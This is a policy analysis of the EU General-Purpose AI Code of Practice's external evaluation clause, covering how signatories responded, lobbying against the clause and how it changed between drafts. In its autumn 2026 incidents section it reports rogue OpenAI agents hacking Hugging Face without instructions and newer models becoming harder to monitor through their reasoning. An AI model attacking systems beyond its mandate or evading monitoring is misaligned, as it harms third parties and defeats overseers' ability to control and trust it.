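A public call for evaluators and the suggested testing time would take 20 business days each, or eight weeks in total. xAI could keep releasing models at this pace and follow the clause if it contracted evaluators in advance and gave them early versions, as it did for Grok 4.20. Otherwise it would have to rely on the exemption for similarly safe models for each release.

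### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office has not announced any action on xAI's compliance with the chapter. The office sent requests for information in August 2026, and xAI may have received one, but the recipients' names are not public. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

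The same newsletter covers an open letter to EU leaders from three policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. xAI's reports illustrate the concern. The AI Office may know who tested Grok 4.6's cyber capabilities, but xAI has told the public only that the testers agreed with it.

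The Commission is investigating the EU's best-known case involving Grok under the Digital Services Act, which regulates platforms, rather than under the AI Act. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X had Grok alter photographs of real people, including children, to undress them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

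External evaluation under the code might not have prevented this. Sexual images of real people are not among the four mandatory risks, so outside evaluators would have looked for the problem only if xAI had identified it as a further systemic risk. In August 2026, xAI reported that Grok 4.6 complied with none of the harmful requests in the company's own child safety test, but that model produces only text.

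## The companies that signed in full and the reservations they stated

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Amazon signed the whole code, including the external evaluation clause. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft published statements giving their reasons and some reservations. None of the four explicitly objected to external evaluation, although Microsoft and Google had asked German officials for a weaker clause months earlier.

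### Who signed and who did not

The European Commission's latest list has 21 companies that signed all three chapters, with xAI listed separately. Fifteen of them are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Most of these build smaller or specialised models, so the external evaluation clause may never apply to them. The list does not show which signatories have a model with systemic risk.

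The list of signatories has shrunk since the Commission first published it on 1 August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported some 26 names. Another early version on the Commission's site had 28. Eight small companies, among them Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, have since dropped off, but no leading developer has. AI Studio Delta has joined. The Commission gives no reason for the removals on its page. Companies can withdraw at any time, but the Commission may also have removed some that do not develop general-purpose models.

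Meta is the best-known developer that has not signed. The major Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, have not signed either. If they offer their models in the EU, they have to prove compliance by other means, as Meta does, and Mätzler adds that the AI Office expects providers to have appointed a representative by now. The Commission has not said whether any Chinese company received one of its August 2026 requests for information.

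### OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 11 July 2025, the day after the code came out, that it would sign. About 24 hours after publication, its spokesman was still saying that the company was examining the text, according to Stieffatre's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*.

In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI said it would sign the code "subject to the current version being formally approved by the AI Board". This protected OpenAI from committing to a text that governments might change or refuse to recognise. The Board and the Commission met the condition by confirming the code on 1 August.

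OpenAI's reasons were partly about safety and partly commercial. It wrote that signing reinforced measures it already had, including its published safety reports and its Red Teaming Network of outside experts who look for weaknesses in its models. The same announcement launched a European campaign to build data centres, bring ChatGPT into schools and support startups. OpenAI complained that regulation had too often taken the limelight in Europe, and said it was time to "flip the script".

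OpenAI's most specific request was that compliance be "as simple and streamlined as possible" for European startups and smaller businesses. Few of those companies will ever train a model with systemic risk, so the request has little bearing on external evaluation. OpenAI also asked the EU to consider how its rules affect the pace of adoption and the supply of energy and training data. The mention of training data may be an indirect reference to copyright.

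### Anthropic

Anthropic announced its decision to sign on 21 July, according to PPC Land. Anthropic wrote that the code advances "transparency, safety and accountability" and that the safety frameworks it requires of signatories would build on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy, first published in 2023, ties Anthropic's safeguards to how dangerous its models could be.

Anthropic set no conditions, but it qualified its support with the words "if thoughtfully implemented". Its main reservation was that safety rules should stay flexible. It had revised its own policy several times in nearly two years, most recently to clarify which attackers one of its security standards was meant to stop. On this view, a regulator that required a specific method too early would lock in mistakes that a company finds only by using the method.

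Anthropic's statement comes closest to discussing external evaluation when it says that the industry is "still developing best practices" for assessing the risks in the code. Microsoft had argued from much the same premise that outside assessment should be optional. Anthropic instead asked for cooperation with the AI Office and "third-party organizations like the Frontier Model Forum".

AI developers founded the Frontier Model Forum, so it could hardly serve as an independent external evaluator of their models under the code's definition. Anthropic was describing the Forum's role in setting standards, not in evaluating models. Still, the example shows how loosely companies use "third-party", a term that can cover a government laboratory or an association of the companies themselves.

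### Google

Google announced on 30 July that it would sign (Euronews, 2025). In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, the company said it hoped that the code, "as applied", would give Europeans access to secure, first-rate AI tools. It acknowledged that the final version was closer to Europe's economic goals than the code had been when drafting began.

Google stated the most detailed reservations of the four companies. It warned that departures from EU copyright law, "steps that slow approvals" and requirements that expose trade secrets could "chill" the development and release of models in Europe, harming Europe's competitiveness.

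Google's reservations about approvals and trade secrets could refer to external evaluation. In February, it had raised the same two concerns with the German finance ministry, saying that mandatory third-party assessments could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. But both reservations could also refer to other parts of the code. The documentation rules or the Model Report could expose trade secrets. "Approvals" is unclear because neither the code nor the Act requires a regulator's approval to release a model. Google may have meant its internal decisions to release a model, or the steps that customers and authorities take before they adopt one.

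If Google meant external evaluation, the final text addresses only part of its complaint. Evaluators must agree to protect confidential information, which reduces the risk to trade secrets. Finding evaluators and letting them work still takes time, unless the model qualifies for an exemption.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters on 18 July that the company would probably sign but still had to read the documents, according to PPC Land. Nanna-Louise Linde, its vice-president for European government affairs, confirmed the decision to sign in a LinkedIn post on 31 July, quoted by CIO Dive (2025). Linde wrote that Microsoft wanted to build trust in its models, support the European AI industry and demonstrate its compliance with EU law.

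Linde's only reservation was a mild criticism of the AI Act as "a complex regulation that would benefit from simplification". In April, Microsoft had asked the drafters to make external assessment optional. The final code made it the default, and Microsoft signed without raising the point again.

The exemptions may have satisfied Microsoft. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association that represents Microsoft and other companies, reacted fairly warmly to the final text. Stieffatre reports that it praised better protection of trade secrets and closer alignment with the scope of the Act. But Microsoft's silence is weak evidence that it had changed its mind, because a company is unlikely to reopen a technical dispute in a short post announcing good news.

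### Mistral and the request for a delay

The French developer Mistral was the first leading AI company to commit to the code, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). About a week earlier, it had joined ASML, Airbus and more than 40 other companies in asking the Commission to postpone the Act.

The EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of European businesses, published the letter. As Pinsent Masons quotes it, the companies wanted a two-year "clock-stop" covering both high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models. They pointed out that the code "has yet to be released", though the duties for general-purpose models were about to begin. The Decoder (2025) reported that they also thought the code went beyond the law.

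On 4 July the Commission refused to delay the duties. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause", according to IAPP. The code appeared six days later, which removed one of the letter's complaints. The duties would start on 2 August whatever Mistral did. It could follow the code, a detailed text that the regulator had promised to accept, or prove its compliance some other way. The Commission offered signatories "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden".

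Asking for a delay and then signing was consistent, because the letter was about when the law should apply and signing was about how to comply once the request for a delay had failed. Signing also carried little risk for Mistral if politicians later changed their minds, since it could withdraw at any time. The Digital Omnibus eventually gave the companies part of what they wanted by postponing the rules for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models.

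Like Mistral, Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image generators, signed the letter and then the code. This weakens Meta's use of the letter to explain its refusal, because two of the AI developers that signed the letter also signed the code.

### Amazon

Amazon was on the Commission's first list of signatories on 1 August 2025. It does not appear to have published an explanation, so any reservations it had are harder to establish. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, said after the code's publication that it "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers", according to Stieffatre. The association also thought the copyright section had got worse.

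CCIA Europe also claimed that signatories would remain at a disadvantage to companies that did not sign. Amazon and Google signed within three weeks, so they evidently judged that the benefits outweighed any such disadvantage. Because the association represents members with different interests, its statement can't be taken as Amazon's own view of external evaluation.

### Which reservations concern external evaluation

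The table sorts the reservations in the four companies' own announcements by subject.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | None | None, but it says that methods for assessing risk are still developing | Not named, though two other concerns could include it | None |
| Copyright | Possibly, in a remark on the supply of training data | None | Departures from EU copyright law | None |
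| Trade secrets | None | None | Requirements that expose them | None |
| Speed of release | Asks how rules affect the pace of adoption | None | "Steps that slow approvals" | None |
| Competitiveness | Europe's productivity gap with the US | Standards should be flexible so that Europe can compete | Harm to Europe's competitiveness | None |
| Complexity | Simpler compliance for smaller companies | None | None | The Act needs simplification |

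The announcements are public relations as well as policy, and a company that objected to independent testing would have had good reason not to say so in them. Microsoft was much franker in its papers to German officials than Linde was in the post. The table therefore doesn't show that the signatories welcomed the clause.

Less is publicly known about what OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral asked for in private than about what Microsoft and Google asked for. In a July 2025 update to *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), OpenAI confirmed that it took part in drawing up the code but did not say what it had asked for. Any or none of the three may have been among the unnamed companies behind the joint paper that Google sent to the German digital ministry.

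### OpenAI's framework under the code

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It serves as the public summary of the safety framework that the code requires, and also as the one required by California's law on advanced AI.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and this "may include independent third-party evaluators". The code is firmer because it makes outside evaluators the default.

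Like xAI, OpenAI is still bound by the code, whatever its public summary says. The full framework that goes to the AI Office may be stricter, and the summary may reflect the looser requirement because it was written for two legal regimes. Still, the procedure in the summary differs from the code's.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests that give a rough indication of whether it might have reached a new "risk tier". Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control each have three tiers. In cyberattacks, for example, a Tier 2 model can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. When deciding whether a model has reached a higher tier, OpenAI also considers evidence that takes more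 work to gather, including expert red-teaming and "resource-intensive third party evaluations".

A new model could be far better than its predecessor at attacking company networks but still be unable to break into critical systems on its own, which would leave both models in OpenAI's Tier 2. Under its own procedure, OpenAI could rely on its own tests, because neither model's result would be near the next threshold. Under the code, the new model would not be similarly safe to the old one, so OpenAI would have to look for outside evaluators for cyberattacks. The outcomes differ because the code compares a model with its reference model, while OpenAI's tiers use fixed thresholds, and a model can improve greatly without reaching the next one.

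OpenAI's framework uses the concept of a similarly safe or safer model only for updates. OpenAI checks every six months whether the Model Report on its most capable models needs revising, with exceptions that closely follow the code's own. OpenAI does not claim in the framework that any particular model was exempt from external evaluation.

OpenAI's approach to harmful manipulation is harder to reconcile with the clause. The company calls this work "exploratory" and thinks the risk may be best handled by monitoring after release "rather than model evaluations before deployment". Manipulation is one of the code's four mandatory risks. If a company runs no serious evaluation of manipulation before release, an outside team has no internal result to check.

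OpenAI's scientific argument is reasonable, because an influence campaign depends on accounts, audiences and repetition, which a test of the model alone reproduces poorly. Microsoft had made a similar argument during the drafting. But the code allows for uncertainty by requiring the company to show why a risk is acceptable, and it does not exempt risks that are hard to measure. The AI Office would have to decide whether monitoring is an adequate substitute.

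OpenAI notes that much of the knowledge relevant to nuclear weapons risk is classified, so researchers cannot fully study that risk outside a classified setting. The only outside evaluators who could do so are probably government bodies, most of them in nuclear-armed states. A public call for evaluators would therefore be of little use, and a company might truthfully report that nobody qualified had responded.

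OpenAI says it has treated models as having reached a threshold when it could not rule this out, which brings in stronger safeguards. This partly makes up for missing evidence and resembles the code's rule that a company without outside evaluators must allow for more uncertainty. OpenAI also promises a yearly review of the framework and a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed the code.

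### Who has tested OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, presents the company's Red Teaming Network and its work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute as support for the code. It doesn't say which models these bodies tested or for how long.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 list of outside testers is more specific. The table compares those testers and the Red Teaming Network with the code's definition of independence.

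| Tester | Risks | Would it count as independent? |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Cyber, biological and chemical | Probably. It is a government body with no apparent dependence on OpenAI |
| UK AI Security Institute | Similar, plus attempts to break safeguards | Probably, for the same reason |
| Microsoft's AI Red Team | Areas including "frontier harms" and psychosocial harms | Doubtful. Microsoft is a major investor and sells products that use OpenAI's models |
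| Red Teaming Network | Various | Depends on what each expert earns from OpenAI and on the contract |

The code's definition concerns whether the evaluator depends on the developer. Microsoft is an unusual case because it invests in OpenAI. OpenAI has no obvious control over Microsoft's staff, but Microsoft loses money if OpenAI's models fail. That would count as financial dependence under a strict reading, while under a lenient one, a company of Microsoft's size would not depend on any single investment. The AI Office has an interest in settling this, because large technology companies own stakes in several AI developers and also have some of the best testing teams.

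No one on the 2025 list was included specifically to test for loss of control or harmful manipulation, although "frontier harms" is broad enough to include some of that work. The list covers testing from before the Commission could enforce the Act, so it does not show how OpenAI treated later models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which was testing GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, could count as independent, but its work would satisfy the clause only if it began before the model's release.

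### The AI Office's scoring system for evaluators

The code leaves companies to decide which evaluators are qualified and independent, and for the first year they did so without further guidance. At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, the AI Office proposed scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. It had selected 20 organisations through a public call, mainly for their experience in evaluating general-purpose models, and experts from 19 of them took part.

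The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises the outcome, which the AI Office published on 21 October. Evaluators should have expertise in the risk and the skills to test for it, and be free of the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Participants were broadly positive but raised questions and concerns, and suggested clearer criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The AI Office stressed that its views might change as the field develops.

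A score could resolve cases that the code's definition leaves open, such as an evaluator that earns 15% of its income from one developer. With a published scale, the developer and its critics would both know roughly how the regulator views such cases. Scoring would also restore some of the benefit of the second draft's advance recognition, without a formal list of approved evaluators.

The same page goes further than the Act's wording by describing the involvement of external evaluators as a "key element" of managing systemic risk "as set out in" Article 55(1)(b). That provision doesn't mention outsiders, and recital 114 allows internal testing. If the AI Office took this position in a formal case, companies that rejected the code would find it harder to defend purely internal testing. However, a workshop summary has no legal force, and the AI Office could not impose a fine based on it.

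### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office announced a Signatory Taskforce on 2 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It is meant to help signatories apply the code consistently. The AI Office chairs it, and only signatories can join. Joining is optional, but BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* reports that most have done so. A separate document, the Vademecum, contains the taskforce's rules of procedure and member list.

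The external evaluation clause is hard to apply consistently. Two companies with almost identical results could disagree on whether a three-point benchmark gain is "minor", or on what counts as an adequate search for evaluators. If they agreed on a common approach in the Taskforce, the AI Office could judge them by the same standard. But that approach might be only as strict as the least willing company accepts, so it matters that the AI Office chairs the meetings.

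There is no public sign that the Taskforce has dealt with external evaluation. The AI Office took its proposal on evaluators' qualifications to the workshop of evaluation experts, and its account of that workshop doesn't mention the Taskforce. The companies may have discussed the subject in their own meetings. Taking the proposal to the workshop was sensible in any case, because developers have an interest in how strictly the regulator defines the independence of the people who test their models.

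### What the Model Reports keep from the public

Signatories explain in the confidential Model Report how they used outside evaluators, or why they used none. OpenAI says it also publishes details of its assessments in system cards, but companies decide how much to include in those cards.

Suppose a system card describes outside tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons but none for manipulation. A reader could not tell which of these explanations was true:

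- The company judged the new model similarly safe or safer for manipulation, and so exempt.
- It looked for qualified evaluators and found none.
- Outside evaluators did test for manipulation, but the company or the evaluators kept the results private.
- The company did not follow the clause.

Only the last of the four cases would break the commitment. The AI Office can tell them apart by reading the Model Report, provided the company has described its decisions accurately. Outsiders can't, so they have no way to establish how often signatories have relied on the exemptions since August 2025. They also can't tell whether unnamed testers were independent, how much time they had, or whether they had access to a version of the model without safeguards.

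Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how evaluators got a model to help with a weapon would be useful to someone who wanted to build one. Publishing the evaluators' names, the length of their work, the risks they covered and the exemption a company relied on would be much less dangerous. The code doesn't require companies to publish these facts separately, but a signatory could do so voluntarily to show that it followed the clause.

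### The incidents of autumn 2026

According to Uuk, who cites a report by Maximilian Henning for Rapporteur, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many safety incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards in response. Henna Virkkunen had mentioned a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by rogue OpenAI agents.

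If an incident undermines a company's safety case, the company has to repeat its full risk assessment, and the external evaluation clause applies again. OpenAI's framework lists a serious incident among the events that could require a new assessment. An agent that attacks another company's systems without instructions is strong evidence about loss of control, so its developer would struggle to argue that nothing material had changed. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has announced whether outside evaluators have re-examined the models involved.

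The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Outside evaluators would have the same difficulty, because access to a model's written reasoning is less useful if the reasoning no longer shows what the model is doing. They would then need more time with the model, or access to its internal calculations, to reach the same level of confidence.

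## Whether lobbying weakened the clause

On 30 April 2025, two days before the legal deadline for the code, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl published a joint investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*. They concluded that large technology companies had "successfully lobbied for a much weaker Code than could have been". The investigation mentions external evaluation only once, where a source at a non-profit says industry resistance to it was far weaker than on copyright. The conclusion could therefore be right about the code as a whole without holding for this clause.

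### What the campaigners found

The two groups interviewed insiders and analysed lobby papers, including confidential ones that Microsoft and Google had given to EU member states. The papers are good evidence of what the companies wanted. The interviews mostly show how the drafting looked to civil society, because nearly everyone quoted works for a campaign group, a think tank or a writers' association. The groups quote none of the thirteen experts who wrote the code, and no company representative describes what happened in the provider workshops.

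Their main finding is that model providers had more access than other stakeholders. More than 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest in the drafting, and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations, but only model providers could attend the workshops with the chairs. The reported guest list had just over 30 names, 15 of them US companies.

The other 350 or so organisations took part in working group meetings and plenaries. They had to submit questions beforehand on a polling platform, where participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. They could not use a chat or unmute themselves. According to the groups' sources, the organisers also committed to circulating minutes of the provider workshops but did not do so. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. According to a participant from the rights organisation Article 19, the organisers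 said at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

Google had made the opposite complaint. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, it said that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". This was true by headcount, since providers made up fewer than one in ten of the approved organisations. They must also have been a minority in the written feedback, as the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. But headcount is a poor measure of influence here, because 30 companies could talk to the drafters directly while 350 organisations shared ten questions.

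Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejected the criticism, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels", according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, which announced dedicated workshops for model providers and for member states. There was a case for such workshops, because providers would have to carry out the measures and knew which ones were practical. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society.

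A more serious allegation came later, on 30 June 2025, when Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that a few leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official. Amin Oueslati had co-written the interface paper in favour of mandatory external assessment, so he had a stake in the outcome. If they were right, those companies could respond to near-final wording that other participants could not see. The public can compare the third draft with the final text, but not with any version in between.

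### The consultants and the Ombudsman complaint

The AI Office hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to support the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three had ties to model providers. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, while the drafting was under way. Accenture, which works closely with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

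Insiders said the consultants managed stakeholders, prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written feedback. The last task matters most for the external evaluation clause because a drafter with about three weeks to read 354 submissions will rely on summaries, whose writers can make an argument look common or marginal. But there is no evidence that a summary misrepresented the arguments about external evaluation, and the experts, not the consultants, wrote the clause.

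Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring. He thought the arrangement "not illegal" but possibly problematic from a democratic point of view. Wavestone would not describe its tasks, and the other two did not respond.

In early June 2025 the two groups turned to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that they planned to file the complaint on 4 June and that the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, the complaint concerned Wavestone and Intellera. The groups argued that the Commission should have rejected both consultancies because they had a direct commercial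 interest in rules for general-purpose models. The Ombudsman had warned in a 2020 case about giving policy contracts to companies with an interest in the market concerned.

The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes several inquiries into conflicts of interest, but the consultants' case is not among its key cases. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three AI inquiries that were open in 2026, covering AI standards, experts' use of AI to assess funding bids, and gaps between the AI Act and the code on matters such as energy reporting. The Ombudsman may have turned down the consultants' case, since it cannot inquire into every complaint, or dealt with it without publicity. Even a finding against the Commission would have concerned how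 it chose its contractors, and would not have shown that their work changed the clause.

### Letters from industry, Washington and Parliament

The clearest public criticism of the clause was a response to the third draft, which made external assessment the default. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* reports that some technology associations said "serious issues remain" and singled out "burdensome" external risk assessments, along with copyright and transparency.

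In April 2025, 15 European digital associations, including Germany's Bitkom, signed *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*, which called the third draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step and asked for simpler requirements and less reporting. The associations did not mention external evaluation, although a drafter could reasonably have counted it among the "heavy and complicated requirements".

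At the end of April, the US Mission to the EU, Washington's diplomatic office in Brussels, also lobbied the Commission. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, which cites Bloomberg, the Mission sent a letter calling the code excessively burdensome and pushing for a pause in implementing the AI Act. The Commission confirmed to journalists that it had received the letter. Neither account mentions external evaluation.

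Those who wanted a stricter code also wrote to Brussels. Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested to Commissioner Virkkunen that assessing some risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Corporate Europe Observatory counts eight, including former members. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, focused on transparency and fundamental rights in its comments on the third draft.

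Two organisations pressed for external evaluation itself. In *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025), filed in the same German lobby register as Microsoft's and Google's papers, the Future of Life Institute said it wanted the code to require testing by qualified and independent third parties. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the stricter clause in the third draft and answered the complaint about burden. It cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the systemic risk provisions would cover only about 25 models, and added that testing, monitoring and transparency would cost a small fraction of what developers spend on the computing power to train such a model.

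So drafters who read only the public letters would have concluded that external evaluation was a secondary issue for both sides. The detailed requests were in the company papers.

### The requests beside the texts

The table compares the known requests about external evaluation with the text the companies were objecting to, or an earlier text that already contained the same idea, and with the final clause. Several unnamed providers wrote the joint paper, which Google sent to the German digital ministry in February 2025. Microsoft's requests are from April.

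| Request | Earlier text | Final text | Granted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make outside assessment optional (joint paper and Microsoft) | Second draft: required if the model might add risk or the provider lacked expertise. Third draft: required unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Required for each systemic risk, unless exempt | No |
| Encourage it only if the model adds risk compared with existing models (Microsoft) | Second draft: a competent provider was exempt if its model added no risk to the market | Exempt if similarly safe or safer than a reference model | Partly, but the idea was already in the second draft |
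| Encourage it only if the provider lacks expertise (Microsoft) | Second draft: expertise could excuse a provider only if its model added no risk | Expertise is not an exemption | No |
| Encourage it only if the provider can find qualified assessors (Microsoft) | Second draft: excused after "a good faith effort" to find one | Excused after an early search, but the provider must allow for extra uncertainty | Yes, but the second draft already had this exemption |
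| Limit outsiders to an API (joint paper) | Second draft: "sufficient" access before release | Access to internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate | No |
| Drop "non-restrictive" access after release (joint paper and Microsoft) | Second draft: "secure and non-restrictive access" | Free access for an adequate number of evaluators whom the company selects | Partly |
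| Bar assessors from publishing (joint paper) | Second draft: assessors could report independently | Evaluators keep some control over publication, within confidentiality terms | No, though the explicit right to report independently is gone |
| Stop recording disagreements with assessors (joint paper) | Second draft: the provider had to state them in its Model Report | The provider states whether and how evaluators' input affected its decision | Mostly |

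Both papers asked for external assessment to be optional, the change that mattered most to the companies, but the final text makes it the default. The drafters initially tightened the rules on when a provider needed outside assessors. They did so in the third draft, published two weeks after the joint paper went to the ministry on 25 February 2025. This timing is weaker evidence that they resisted the lobbying than it looks, because they had originally planned to release the draft in mid-February and may have settled the clause before the paper arrived. Still, the papers repeat arguments that providers could have made in the workshops, so the drafters had probably heard them already.

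A resemblance between a lobbying request and the final text proves little about influence. Two of Microsoft's three conditions, for example, look like the exemptions in Appendix 3.5, but the drafters had included versions of both in the second draft in December 2024, four months before Microsoft's paper. The third condition was new. It would have encouraged outside evaluation only for providers that lacked expertise of their own, which would have excused nearly all the leading developers, and the drafters did not adopt it.

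The removal of the duty to record disagreements is the change most likely to have been a concession, because the joint paper had objected to that duty. Companies must still explain how the evaluators' input affected the release decision, which would often reveal a disagreement, but they could describe that input in general terms. Even here, the drafters may only have been cutting text, since they wrote in the third draft that they had focused on streamlining and simplifying the code.

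The changes to access after release are also consistent with lobbying, but they are better justified because "non-restrictive" was a vague term. The drafters replaced it with narrower access of higher quality. Companies gained control over who gets access, but they failed to stop evaluators from getting the version with the fewest safeguards.

Some of the weakening has no obvious link to these requests. For example, the final text dropped the AI Office's option to recognise evaluators in advance. Companies lost a safe choice and now have to defend each evaluator's qualifications themselves, so the change is hard to see as a concession to them.

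### The change between the first and second drafts

The clause lost most of its force between 14 November and 19 December 2024, when the drafters introduced the exemptions. The known requests for a weaker clause date from February 2025 or later, so they cannot have caused that change.

The drafters had also raised the idea of exemptions themselves, in the open questions beneath the clause in the first draft. They had asked when testing would be unnecessary, and the exemption for models that add no risk addresses that question. The exemption for providers that find no evaluator allows for an immature evaluation industry.

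The exemptions predate the requests that most resemble them, but this doesn't rule out earlier influence. Providers had a workshop on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, and Google sent its first paper to the German economy ministry the same day. Microsoft sent one on 13 December, six days before the second draft. The drafters' questions in November may have come from conversations with providers.

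In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the drafters also warned that feedback adopted at that stage might not remain in the final code, and that where text was unchanged, "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". In any comparison of this kind, an unchanged sentence from December 2024 is therefore not evidence that they had rejected a request, though that explanation no longer applied by July 2025.

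### Copyright and the list of systemic risks

The campaigners' case is much stronger on two other parts of the code. The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that every provider of an upper-tier model had to assess. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for this assessment to become optional. In the third draft, the drafters moved the risk to a list of others "for potential consideration". Providers then had to assess it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

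On copyright, the companies said that requiring due diligence on other companies' datasets reversed the burden of proof, and the third draft softened the requirement to "reasonable efforts". The drafters also replaced a prohibition on copyright-infringing uses of a model with "reasonable efforts to mitigate the risks" of infringing output. In both areas the companies asked for a specific change and the next draft contained something very close to it. The campaigners saw obligations becoming encouragements between the second and third drafts. External evaluation, however, became more of an obligation in the same round.

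Even the clearer cases don't quite prove that lobbying caused the changes. The identical wording shows that Google and Microsoft coordinated, or that both used the joint paper, but not that the drafters followed them. There was a legal argument for moving discrimination off the mandatory list, because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much smaller models can discriminate too. Microsoft also asked the drafters to take harmful manipulation off the list, but they kept it on.

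Not every concession lasted. The campaign group Open Future thought the third draft would leave the downloading of pirated books outside the code, but the final copyright chapter restricts collection from piracy sites. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on copyright and fundamental rights in the final text. In the same statement, quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, he said that "model providers obtained important concessions". He did not specify which ones there, so the remark supports the general claim but is not evidence about external evaluation.

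### Other reasons for the changes

The drafters had reasons other than lobbying to add exemptions. One of their stated principles was proportionality, meaning that a measure should be necessary and not too burdensome for what it achieves. If a company releases a minor update that scores no better than the previous model on dangerous tasks, a second round of outside testing would take weeks and probably reveal little. The drafters could have arrived at the exemption for similarly safe models by applying this principle, without any lobbying. The principle also required stricter measures where risk was higher or uncertain, which may be why the exemption has so many conditions.

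The shortage of evaluators explains the exemption for failed searches better than lobbying does. Microsoft and Google complained that there were too few evaluators, but interface, which wanted a mandatory clause, also accepted that there was a shortage and proposed an exemption after a failed four-week search. Because the two sides agreed on the exemption, its presence in the final text doesn't show that either of them won.

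Legal caution is a weaker explanation. The drafters wrote that the provisions of the AI Act had "principally guided" them, and the Commission and the AI Board would have to find the finished code adequate. Recital 114 allows internal testing, so caution would have favoured making external evaluation optional. The drafters did not make it optional, which suggests that legal doubts affected this clause less than the companies hoped. Caution might explain smaller changes, such as limiting the clause to model evaluations, which the Act requires, and leaving out reviews of a company's whole safety framework.

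The need for signatures is harder to separate from lobbying. A civil society representative told the campaigners that the code's authors did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some in the EU had made the signatures of large technology companies "the currency of the Code's success", which let the companies dilute the text by threatening not to sign. They thought the Commission should be ready to adopt a stricter code without the companies' agreement, and at the time it still had the power to give a code general validity across the EU.

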